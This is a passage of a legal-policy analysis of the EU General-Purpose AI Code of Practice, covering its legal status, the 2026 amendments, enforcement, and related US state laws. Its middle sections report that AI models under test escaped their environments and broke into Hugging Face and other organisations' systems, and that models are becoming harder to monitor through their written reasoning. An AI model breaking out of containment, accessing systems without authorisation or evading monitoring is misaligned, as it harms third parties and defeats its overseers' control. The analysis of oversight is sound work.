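Signing the Code is formally voluntary, and signatories can leave. Refusing to sign is not an infringement, and Meta's refusal did not bar it from the EU market. The legislators who amended the Act in 2026 described codes of practice as having "limited legal effect".

One argument against calling the Code voluntary is that the duties underneath it are binding. A company must assess systemic risks even if it declines the Code's method for doing so. If it chooses another method, it has to justify that choice to a regulator that has already approved the Code and uses it as a point of comparison. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* advises providers of models with systemic risk to study the Code for best practice, especially because the Act's obligations apply independently of it. A provider that takes this advice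 may end up following much of the Code without signing it.

The Commission calls the Code a voluntary tool, yet asks for the signature of someone with enough authority "to bind the provider" to it, such as a senior executive. The signature commits the company in some sense, but the Act sets no separate penalty for breaking that commitment.

Signing the Code is therefore voluntary, but that word understates the Code's influence, especially on companies that, unlike Meta, can't afford to build a separate case for compliance.

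### The approval power that legislators removed

Until July 2026, the original Article 56(6), as printed by Springlex, allowed the Commission to go beyond an opinion by approving a code through an implementing act and giving it "a general validity within the Union". The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced that paragraph. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

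| Subject | Original Article 56(6) | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing whether a code covers Articles 53 and 55 | AI Office and Board | Commission, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board" |
| Publishing the assessment | AI Office and Board | Commission |
| Monitoring how participants meet a code's objectives | AI Office and Board | Commission and Board |
| Approving a code and giving it general validity | Commission, through an implementing act | No such power |

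The change from "AI Office" to "Commission" makes no practical difference, because the Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission. The change to the Board's role matters more, because the Board used to assess codes alongside the AI Office and now gives an opinion, which the Commission must consider seriously but can reject. Member states also lost their vote on approval, since a committee of their representatives would have voted on the implementing act. They can still issue opinions on codes through the Board without being asked.

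The Act never defined "general validity". On the more convincing, narrower reading, approval would have settled throughout the EU that the Code was a valid way to demonstrate compliance. On a broader reading, approval might have extended the Code to providers that had not signed it. But legislators would hardly have needed the separate power in Article 56(9) to impose common rules if approval could already make a code binding on everyone.

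Recital 41 of the Official Journal text explains the change. Legislators wanted the Commission to adopt uniform conditions only where strictly necessary, and they considered formal approval unnecessary because codes have limited legal effect and grant no presumption of conformity. This argument is partly circular, since approval was the one step that could have increased a code's legal effect. It is right on the main point, though, because even an approved code would not have granted a presumption of conformity.

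The Commission appears never to have used the power. Its August 2025 assessment was an opinion, not an implementing act. The amending regulation also contains no transitional rule for an approved code, which legislators would probably have needed if the Commission had approved one.

### What an "approved code of practice" now means

Legislators removed the approval procedure but left the word "approved" in Articles 53(4) and 55(2). Both provisions first allow providers to rely on codes of practice, then require any provider that follows neither an "approved code of practice" nor a harmonised standard to show alternative means of compliance.

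Under a literal reading of the law, no code can now be approved, so even signatories would have to demonstrate alternative means of compliance. That would make the permission to rely on a code pointless. The same problem existed in the Code's first year, when the Commission had assessed it but not formally approved it.

Recital 41 offers a better answer. It states that providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate", so an approved code would be one with a positive adequacy assessment. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that recitals do not bind on their own but that courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles, so this reading should hold.

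The recital itself wrongly cites Article 54(2), which concerns the representatives of providers from outside the EU, instead of Article 55(2). The intention is clear enough, but legislators could have avoided both problems by changing one word in each article.

### What remains of the fallback powers

The 2026 regulation left Article 56(9) unchanged, so the Act still contains the Commission's power to impose common rules in place of an unfinished or inadequate code.

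It is unclear whether the Commission could still replace the Code with binding common rules. In Article 56(9) of the AI Act, the deadline of 2 August 2025 appears to apply only to finishing the code, so the Commission could reassess the Code in 2028, find it inadequate and adopt such rules. Recital 117, however, mentions common rules only if a code is unfinished or inadequate "by the time this Regulation becomes applicable", and that time has passed. The article should prevail over the recital, but a provider that opposed the new rules could cite the recital against them.

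The AI Act lets the Commission adopt common rules if it finds the labelling code inadequate, and sets no date for doing so. Legislators did not give the Commission the same undated power for general-purpose models.

Common specifications are another possible fallback. The Commission adopts these technical specifications itself when standards are missing or insufficient. Article 41 would attach a presumption of conformity to them, so they would give providers more protection than the Code does. The Commission calls this presumption "unique to harmonised standards", which is true only of the documents now available to providers.

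Under Article 41, the Commission can write common specifications only if it has requested a harmonised standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline or delivered something inadequate. It has not requested one for general-purpose models. The 2026 regulation requires it to request more standards "without undue delay", but only to help high-risk systems comply with the Act and other product laws together.

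The Commission can also update the Act's lists of required documentation through delegated acts, which supplement or amend details of a law. These updates could change what providers record about a model, but not how much risk is acceptable. If the Code failed, the Commission's safest option would probably be to have it revised, which Article 56 encourages.

### The day a harmonised standard appears

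The first harmonised standard for general-purpose models may cover only some of the duties, and the Act is unclear about what should happen to the rest.

Suppose CEN and CENELEC publish a standard for protecting model weights in March 2030, and the Commission cites it in the Official Journal that September. On a literal reading of the Act, from March signatories could no longer rely on the Code, even for incident reporting, which the new standard would not cover.

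Recital 117 suggests a more sensible reading, in which the standard would replace the Code only for the duties the standard covers. Osprey's provider could then follow the standard for security from September, with a presumption of conformity, and continue to use the Code for everything else. If it preferred the Code's security measures, it could present them as alternative adequate means of compliance, but it would have to explain why they were still good enough.

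The Code would not expire on either date, and signatories would remain signatories until they withdrew or the Code changed. Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage revisions "in particular in light of emerging standards", so a revision could remove the overlapping measures before a standard took effect.

### Whether a court could review the Code

The EU's Court of Justice can annul acts of EU institutions that have legal effects on others. A direct challenge to the Code would be difficult because independent experts wrote it and companies choose whether to sign it.

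The adequacy assessment is a better target for a direct challenge because the Commission issued it. EU law excludes opinions from such challenges, but the court considers what an act does as well as its title. Meta could argue that the assessment worsened its position by making the Code the recognised route to compliance. The Commission could reply that the duty to show alternative means comes from the Act and that Meta was free to sign. The Commission probably has the stronger case. The normal two-month limit for a direct challenge ran out in autumn 2025, though a new assessment of a revised Code could start a new period.

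An implementing act approving the Code would have been much easier to challenge. Legislators simplified the process for the Commission by removing the power to adopt one, but this also removed the clearest opportunity for judicial review.

The assessment could still reach the Court of Justice through a national court. In a 2021 case brought by the French Banking Federation, the court held that companies could not seek annulment of the EU banking authority's non-binding guidelines, but that it could examine their validity when a national court asked. The same reasoning might apply to the Commission's opinion. It is less certain that the court would interpret the Code itself. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), it treated a harmonised standard as part of EU law, partly because of the legal effects that follow from citation in the Official Journal. The Code does not have those effects.

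The Code's content is most likely to come before judges in a dispute over a fine. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase fines on providers of general-purpose models, and it would have to decide what Articles 53 and 55 require. If it ruled, for example, that Article 55 does not require external testing, that measure could remain in the Code, but the Commission could no longer fine a provider merely for leaving it out.

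## The Code in use, August 2025 to December 2026

During the Code's first year, the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models. It gained that power on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into another company's systems. By early December the Commission had sent two rounds of questions but had not announced a breach by any provider. The Code's text had not changed.

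### The year without fines

Until August 2026 the AI Office relied on cooperation, and Mätzler describes its approach in that period as very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm represents providers in their dealings with the regulator, so he saw this first-hand, but from the providers' side.

The public saw little of what signatories did in that year. Signatories send their full Frameworks and Model Reports to the AI Office and must publish summaries only in some cases. Much of what outsiders can read was written by the companies themselves, such as the compliance framework Anthropic published in December 2025 and OpenAI's July 2026 account of how its practices matched the Code. Outsiders can use these documents later to hold a company to what it said, but a company is unlikely to list its own shortcomings in them.

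No independent body appears to have scored the signatories against the whole Code. Wang and colleagues assessed the White House commitments by looking for published evidence of each promise, but that method would work poorly here because the most important evidence is confidential. Anyone can check whether a company has met its duty to publish a training-data summary, and in January 2026 researchers found no summaries from five of the best-known signatories. That duty is not part of the Code, but the result is a reason not to treat a signature as evidence of compliance.

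The AI Office set up the Signatory Taskforce on 30 January 2026. Its early subjects included harmful manipulation and forecasts of when models will reach the next risk tier, two areas where the Code leaves companies a lot of discretion. Because each signatory defines its own tiers, two companies' forecasts may describe different levels of danger. Manipulation is harder to test than hacking, where a model either solves a task or does not. The taskforce can help companies agree on methods, but its members are the companies that have to apply them.

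### An official reading of Commitment 8

The Commission has also begun to publish interpretations of the Code. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), dated 28 October, covers all three measures of Commitment 8, which concerns responsibility within the company. It concentrates on the first measure, where the Commission sees the greatest need for clarification.

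Measure 8.1 divides responsibility for risks into four roles, and the other two measures concern resources and a healthy risk culture. Words such as "appropriate" and "healthy" make it unclear how much a company has to do and when the AI Office should object.

The report interprets the Code much as a lawyer would interpret a statute, starting with the ordinary meaning of the words, then considering the surrounding text and related law, and then the purpose of the measure. It also applies two principles of EU law: proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should be read so that it has a practical effect. It compares the measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

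Suppose a company makes its chief risk officer responsible for monitoring risks but gives her no computing power to run tests. She would have to rely on results from the research team she is supposed to monitor. A job title and a salary might count as appropriate resources on a generous reading, but probably not on one based on the measure's purpose, because the measure would achieve very little if they were enough.

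A signatory that ignores the report's checklist should expect questions about it, even though the report does not amend the Code. The report came out awkwardly late for companies, more than 15 months after the Code and almost three months after enforcement began. By then, signatories had already had to describe their division of responsibilities in their Frameworks.

### What the Commission can do since August 2026

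The AI Office can request documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and issue fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) summarises its powers. In practice these form a ladder:

| Step | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | The provider supplies documents and other information needed to check compliance with Articles 53 and 55. |
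| Model evaluation (Article 92) | The Commission gets access to the model and examines it, if necessary with independent experts. |
| Corrective measures | The provider has to put a problem right or reduce a risk. |
| Market restriction | In serious cases, the Commission limits the model's availability in the EU or has it withdrawn. |
| Fine (Article 101) | The provider pays up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. |

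The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, 3% would be only €6 million, so the limit is €15 million.

The Commission can fine a provider before the other steps have failed. According to Mondaq, it can also fine a provider that ignores an information request, gives a misleading answer or obstructs an evaluation. In an information request, the Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn the provider about these fines.

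The regulation that governs evaluations and fines entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers themselves took effect. The regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, sets out how providers must give access to a model, how the Commission selects outside experts, and what rights providers have to see the file and respond in writing to preliminary findings. A fine was therefore unlikely in the first few months.

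The AI Office also opened several channels for complaints. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists a general complaints tool, a whistleblower tool, and a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. In 2025, the Code's chairs and vice-chairs had asked for a reporting channel of this kind for employees. A complaint can give the AI Office grounds to send a request, though it does not establish a breach. Complaints matter because the Office otherwise depends heavily on documents written by the companies it supervises.

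### Whether the AI Office has enough people

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports staff figures obtained from a Commission official in late July. The AI Office had 145 people in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Code's chairs and vice-chairs had wanted 100 for AI safety alone. The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, subject to the 2027 EU budget, but even if all of them went to the safety team, it would have only 76 people.

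The office has outside help from Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who is its Lead Scientific Adviser, and from a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. According to the European Commission, panel members serve renewable 24-month terms, and most work in academia. They can advise on a difficult evaluation, but serving on the panel is not a full-time enforcement job.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. She expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years". Before enforcement began, SaferAI and other organisations had written to the Commission, asking it to use its powers with confidence. They had reason to fear that it would not, because Donald Trump had just accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced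 an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. The AI Office planned to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

### The first requests for information

The Commission first used its new powers in the last week of August 2026, by asking AI developers for information. Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more plausible because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August, after an interview with Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen.

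The recipients fell into two groups. The first, developers of some of the most advanced models, received questions about safety and security. Virkkunen did not name them, but said some providers were not sent these questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them. The second group was more than 30 companies that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. In October Arab48 reported that more than 30 companies were having their safety measures reviewed, but this appears to merge the two groups.

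The safety questions closely followed the Code's Safety and Security chapter. Euractiv and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, report what the Commission wanted to know:

| Subject | Questions | Corresponding part of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Security | How does the provider stop people or AI from stealing the model? Can models break out of the environments in which they run? | Security Goal, which counts AI models as insiders |
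| External evaluation | How much access do outside evaluators get? What does the provider do with safety recommendations from outside? | Independent testing before and after release |
| Monitoring | How does the provider follow the use of a model after release? | Continued risk analysis after release |

A signatory that had kept the records the Code requires should have been able to answer the requests from its files. A provider that had not signed the Code would have had more work to do, even though the requests were made under the Act, not the Code.

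In November Virkkunen described testing by external experts as an obligation under the AI Act for very capable models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The wording of the Act does not support her, since only the Code makes external testing the norm. She may have been speaking loosely to journalists, but if the AI Office takes the same view, it will be treating a voluntary measure as law, which Meta could contest.

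The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Commission distinguishes simple requests from those it makes by formal decision. According to Euractiv, an unanswered request leads first to another request and only then to a possible fine, but Mondaq's account of the fines does not mention the second request. The difference has not mattered so far. All the companies had replied by early November, Virkkunen said in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, and the AI Office was analysing the answers.

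### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. Both companies had signed all three chapters of the Code.

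| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents probably attacked Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident. |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its three incidents. |
| 31 July | Commission officials confirm that both companies had informed them before going public. |
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin. |
| Late August | The AI Office sends its first information requests. |
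| September | The Commission confirms that OpenAI has not filed a formal report on a further incident. |
| 9 October | The Scientific Panel holds a special meeting on loss of control. |
| 6 November | The Commission sends OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the incidents. |

In her speech to the Scientific Panel, Virkkunen also mentioned similar incidents involving Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The incidents involving evaluators are awkward for the Code because it puts no direct duties on evaluators, though it relies on them as an independent check on companies. If a signatory's model causes harm while an evaluator is testing it, the signatory has to find out and report it.

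### What the Code required before the incidents

Signatories to the Code commit to assessing the risks of loss of control and cyber offence, isolating models, and stopping if the risks are unacceptable. These commitments apply both before and after release.

The Code calls for realistic tests, which makes it more important to isolate the model being tested. For cyber offence, a realistic test can mean giving the model hacking tools and removing most of its safeguards. A company that tests conscientiously may therefore run its most dangerous configuration inside its own network, and poor isolation there could do more damage than an inadequate test would.

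When a model leaves its test environment, the isolation that the Code asks for has failed. That alone does not prove that the company broke its commitment, since the Code requires measures to be appropriate but not infallible. To decide whether they were appropriate, the AI Office would have to compare what each company wrote in its Framework with the protection the company had in place that day. Constantin, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient.

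### What the companies reported and when

OpenAI's August 2026 technical report dates the company's own discovery to 20 July. If the Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches applied, an initial report was due by 25 July.

The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that both providers had informed the Commission of the incidents "bilaterally before they become public". OpenAI must therefore have contacted the Commission within about a day of its discovery. It is not publicly known whether that first contact contained everything the Code requires in an initial report. OpenAI also filed a formal serious-incident report, but Hennis (2026) suggests in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act may not have required it.

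Anthropic's case shows a weakness in the Code's reporting deadlines, which set no time limit for discovering an incident. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's incidents dated back to April. If the company noticed them only in July, it could have met the Code's deadline by reporting them within days, even though months had passed since the first one. Virkkunen told ECO that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing and that the Commission had learnt of some incidents from the press.

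In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The headline of Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* presents this as a failure to follow EU rules, but the article says the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported.

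Part of the uncertainty comes from the Act's definition of a serious incident, which lists results such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property, but not cybersecurity breaches. The Code includes these breaches, so signatories have promised to report some incidents that the Act may not cover. The Code also lets signatories judge whether a breach is serious, which may explain why OpenAI formally reported only one of the two incidents.

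### Whether the Act applies to models under test

Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the most consequential AI security incident to date probably falls outside the reporting duty, because Article 2(8) of the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. That would be odd for a law that lists loss of control as a systemic risk, since developers will often discover such behaviour in tests.

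The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe. This is a strong argument against the exemption in OpenAI's case, because testing a model after its release is not pre-market testing, even if it takes place in a laboratory.

The Commission has taken a broader position that would also cover unreleased models. An official quoted by Punto Informatico said that it would not apply the rules during the testing phase, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This position is legally weaker, because the exemption depends on whether the model is on the market, not on where the harm occurs. The Commission could add that Article 55 expressly covers systemic risks from a model's development.

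Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The doubt would be greatest for an incident that involved only an unreleased model. A signatory would still have promised to report it, and the Code might be the only basis for expecting a report. That is useful as long as companies keep their word, but the Commission would have no clear way to punish one that did not.

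OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July all happened before the Commission could impose fines. The Commission would have a stronger case for acting on what the companies did afterwards, for instance if they left incidents out of their reports or failed to improve their safeguards.

### The questions of November 2026

Reports in October described the Commission as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. At that stage, the investigation consisted of requests for information on the three subjects in the August letters. Questions about the incidents themselves followed on Friday 6 November. According to Diário de Notícias, the Commission asked both companies:

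- how many incidents there had been
- what kinds of incidents had occurred in Europe
- which models had caused them
- how the companies had changed their practices afterwards

The second and third questions matter legally. If a model was already on the EU market, its provider can hardly rely on the exemption for testing. If the harm reached Europe, the Commission's theory of when the Act applies becomes relevant. The fourth question corresponds to the Code's rule that a serious incident can require a signatory to revise its Framework and Model Report.

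The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to a Rapporteur article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). One common monitoring method is to read the reasoning a model writes down before it acts. Küsters thinks this offers little protection in practice because, although someone examining a single record afterwards may see clearly what went wrong, a company would have to raise the alarm in time across millions of records.

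This affects both signatories' monitoring after release and the access they give independent evaluators to models' written reasoning. If that reasoning became less informative, signatories could meet both commitments but learn less from them. They would then have to find better methods, because the Code requires them to work at the state of the art.

### No finding and no revised Code

Virkkunen said on 9 November that requests for information always come first and that the Commission could still open investigations. Two weeks later, Uuk said the Commission was still gathering information about the incidents. By early December there was no public sign that it had evaluated a model under its new powers, ordered corrective measures or started proceedings for a fine. It had also not cleared either company.

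Four months is a short time for such a difficult case, and a hasty decision might not survive in court. But the AI Office will eventually need to do more than ask questions if it wants companies to take the later steps seriously. The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and several researchers argued this in an open letter to EU leaders, according to Uuk. They called for the full range of measures, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

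Their letter also criticised the system's reliance on providers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. The incidents support their argument, since a regulator that learns of some incidents from newspapers cannot assume that its records are complete. An evaluation under Article 92 would let the Commission test a model itself, but it would not show what the model did in a company's laboratory in April.

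The Code has not changed since July 2025. In accounts of the AI Board meeting on 18 November 2026 and the Act's Advisory Forum meeting two days earlier, Uuk mentions recent technological developments but no revision. The Commission has so far clarified the Code through the taskforce and its report on Commitment 8, which is quicker than reopening negotiations with hundreds of participants. An interpretation can explain what "appropriate" means, but it could not easily add a deadline for discovering incidents or duties for outside evaluators, which would require a new text.

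## Laws and agreements that followed the Code

Within 15 months of the Code's publication, three US states passed laws on the most advanced AI models, six companies signed an accord with the White House, and the EU produced a second code of practice, on labelling AI-generated content. Several of these texts resemble the Code, but that alone is poor evidence of influence, because they may share an older source with it. A text that cites the Code, accepts compliance with it or copies its terms is much better evidence that the Code set a precedent.

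By that test, the Code has been a precedent mainly within the EU. The labelling code reuses the Code's method, while the state laws mostly copy one another. An Illinois bill that would have recognised the Code had stalled by May 2026.

### The labelling code

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies to mark and label certain AI-generated content. In June 2026, the Commission published a code on how to do this. Six independent experts wrote it with input from more than 180 stakeholders, including AI companies, academics, public bodies and civil society groups, The Brussels Times reported.

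The first section explains how providers of generative AI systems should mark audio, images, video and text so that software can detect that AI generated or altered them. The second is for deployers, the organisations that use such systems professionally. They have to label deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text or it is under editorial control. A news site that automatically publishes AI-written election reports would therefore have to label them.

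The rules on signing, withdrawing from and staying out of the transparency code are largely the same as those for the general-purpose Code. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), companies can sign one section without the other, but cannot pick individual commitments. Their signatures were conditional on a positive adequacy assessment, so no company had to commit to a text that the Commission might later reject.

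The labelling code passes the test, since the same office reused the method and much of the procedure. But Article 50(7), which legislators adopted before drafting of the general-purpose Code began, already required the AI Office to facilitate codes on labelling. The decision to have a second code therefore did not depend on the first, though the first could influence how the AI Office organised the work.

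### Why the labelling code has more signatories

About 190 organisations had signed the labelling code by the end of July 2026, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026). The general-purpose Code had 22 signatories in September 2026, including xAI.

The main reason is probably that far more organisations can use the labelling code. Few companies develop general-purpose models, but an airline or a fashion house can publish an AI-generated video. Lufthansa, Bulgari and the energy company Iberdrola signed the section for deployers. The first section is also open to model developers and suppliers of watermarking tools, although the marking duty does not bind them directly. Around half the signatories are small or recently established companies.

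The two lists overlap much more among model developers. CADE names ten companies that signed the section for providers, and eight of them had also signed the general-purpose Code. The other two are Meta and Synthesia, which makes AI-generated videos.

Meta's signature suggests that the content matters too. The labelling code has no copyright chapter and does not commit signatories to letting outsiders test their models for dangerous capabilities. It also gives companies that operate across the EU one recognised method to show to all the national authorities that enforce the labelling duties. The general-purpose Code cannot offer this advantage because the AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models.

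The labelling code may cover a smaller share of the organisations with labelling duties than the general-purpose Code covers of leading model developers, so its higher number does not mean that it has been more successful.

### Three state laws compared with the Code

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, less than three months after the Code came out. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The New York and Illinois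 laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, finds that the Code and all three laws have four elements in common: a safety framework, risk assessment, risk mitigation and some publication. The details differ:

| Subject | The Code (Safety and Security chapter) | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
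| Main threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP and annual revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California |
| Framework | Full version to the AI Office, public summary only if necessary | Published, with redactions | Published, with redactions | Published, with redactions, from 2028 |
| First incident report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours in such cases | 72 hours, or 24 hours in such cases |
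| Outside checks | Independent tests of the model, with two exceptions | None required, but the developer discloses how far it used outside evaluators | None required, but the developer discloses whether it used them | Annual audit of compliance from 2028 |

The Illinois column follows the engrossed bill, the version that one chamber passes and sends to the other. CSIS gives the normal Illinois deadline as 15 days, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets it at 72 hours.

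The state laws cover fewer models than the Code does. Osprey, the invented model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, would fall under the Code but under none of the three laws. CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that, as of May 2026, three models had exceeded 10^26 FLOP and about 15 were between 10^25 and 10^26. The true numbers may be higher, since developers often keep their training compute secret.

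The laws also cover fewer harms. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have contributed in one of the ways the law lists, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The list does not include large-scale manipulation, one of the four risks the Code requires developers to assess.

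This makes the incident deadlines harder to compare than they appear in the table. New York and Illinois require most reports sooner than the Code does, but may require them for fewer events. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, a signatory to the Code would have five days to report the theft. California and Illinois would not require a report for the theft alone, because they count unauthorised access to weights only if it leads to death or bodily injury.

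The outside checks also differ in purpose. The Code's evaluators test what a model can do, while Illinois's auditors check whether the company has followed the law and its own framework. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass the audit even if its model were dangerous. Illinois is clearer about independence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may pay for the audit, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The Code does not specify when payment from a developer would compromise an evaluator's independence.

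California and Illinois also require developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. In Illinois, a company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. The EU can impose much larger fines, but only for breaking the AI Act, not the Code or a framework written under it. However, California gives developers more freedom over what they promise. According to an official California Legislature analysis (2025), SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

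### Whose wording the states copied

New York and Illinois copied California's SB 53 rather than the Code. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a developer's framework must cover, from risk thresholds to the internal use of models. The Illinois bill lists the same ten in the same order and in almost the same words. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as using one core template.

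New York's governor reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace all of it with California's law. She and the bill's sponsor then agreed to replace much of the text but keep several original provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) also lists parts of the EU's AI Act among the frameworks the Illinois law builds on. Its examples are general kinds of duty, such as risk assessments and incident reports, so they show a resemblance but don't establish that Illinois took anything from the Code.

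SB 53 opens with 16 findings that explain its purpose. They mention the frameworks that developers had already adopted and a report by California's working group on frontier AI, but not the Code. Newsom had set up the working group after vetoing an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. SB 53's framework duties require a company to describe how it incorporates "international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", which is the closest they come to recognising foreign rules. A developer could mention the Code there, but does not have to.

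### Proposals to accept the Code in place of state rules

In August 2025, while SB 53 was still before the legislature, OpenAI asked California to accept the Code in place of the state's own requirements. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, proposed that the state treat developers as compliant if they signed the Code or a similar framework, or had a safety agreement with a US federal agency. He argued that this would avoid duplication, and that the Code and the federal government's AI testing centre could support "the kind of safety reviews and testing that a state simply cannot do".

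The concern about duplication was reasonable, since a developer might otherwise have to describe the same tests to several regulators in different formats. But under Lehane's proposal, signing the Code would have been enough for California, whereas in Europe the Commission still checks whether signatories follow it. At the time, the Commission could not yet enforce the duties behind the Code.

In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the Substack writer nomadsvagabonds also objected that SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety protocols, whereas the Code treats public disclosure as optional. This is largely correct, and Californians could have lost the access to these documents that the state's law was about to give them.

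California's SB 53 lets developers rely on designated federal rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, but it leaves out the European part of the proposal. In New York, a new state office can approve federal laws or guidance as alternative standards for incident reporting, according to Davis Polk. The Illinois bill's interoperability section also covers only federal rules, and only those that require comparable audits.

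Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), came much closer to what OpenAI wanted. It would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would normally have had to publish a safety protocol and a report on its model. A developer with a substantially similar protocol could instead have agreed to be bound by the safety requirements "adopted under Article 56" of the EU's AI Act, or reached a testing agreement with a federal agency.

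SB 3444 refers to the Code indirectly, through Article 56, the Code's legal basis. OpenAI supported the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*.

Under the bill, following the Code would have brought more legal protection in Illinois than it does in the EU, where it gives neither a presumption of conformity nor immunity from claims after a disaster. That would have been an odd use of a text its drafters wrote to reduce the risk of such disasters. The bill also shows that a foreign legislature can accept the Code without strengthening safety rules.

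The Illinois bill SB 3444 is the best evidence of a precedent outside the EU, but it was only a proposal. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it in February 2026, and the Senate extended its committee deadline three times. On 22 May the Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). About six weeks later Illinois enacted SB 315 instead. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI endorsed that law too.

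### The White House accord and earlier international texts

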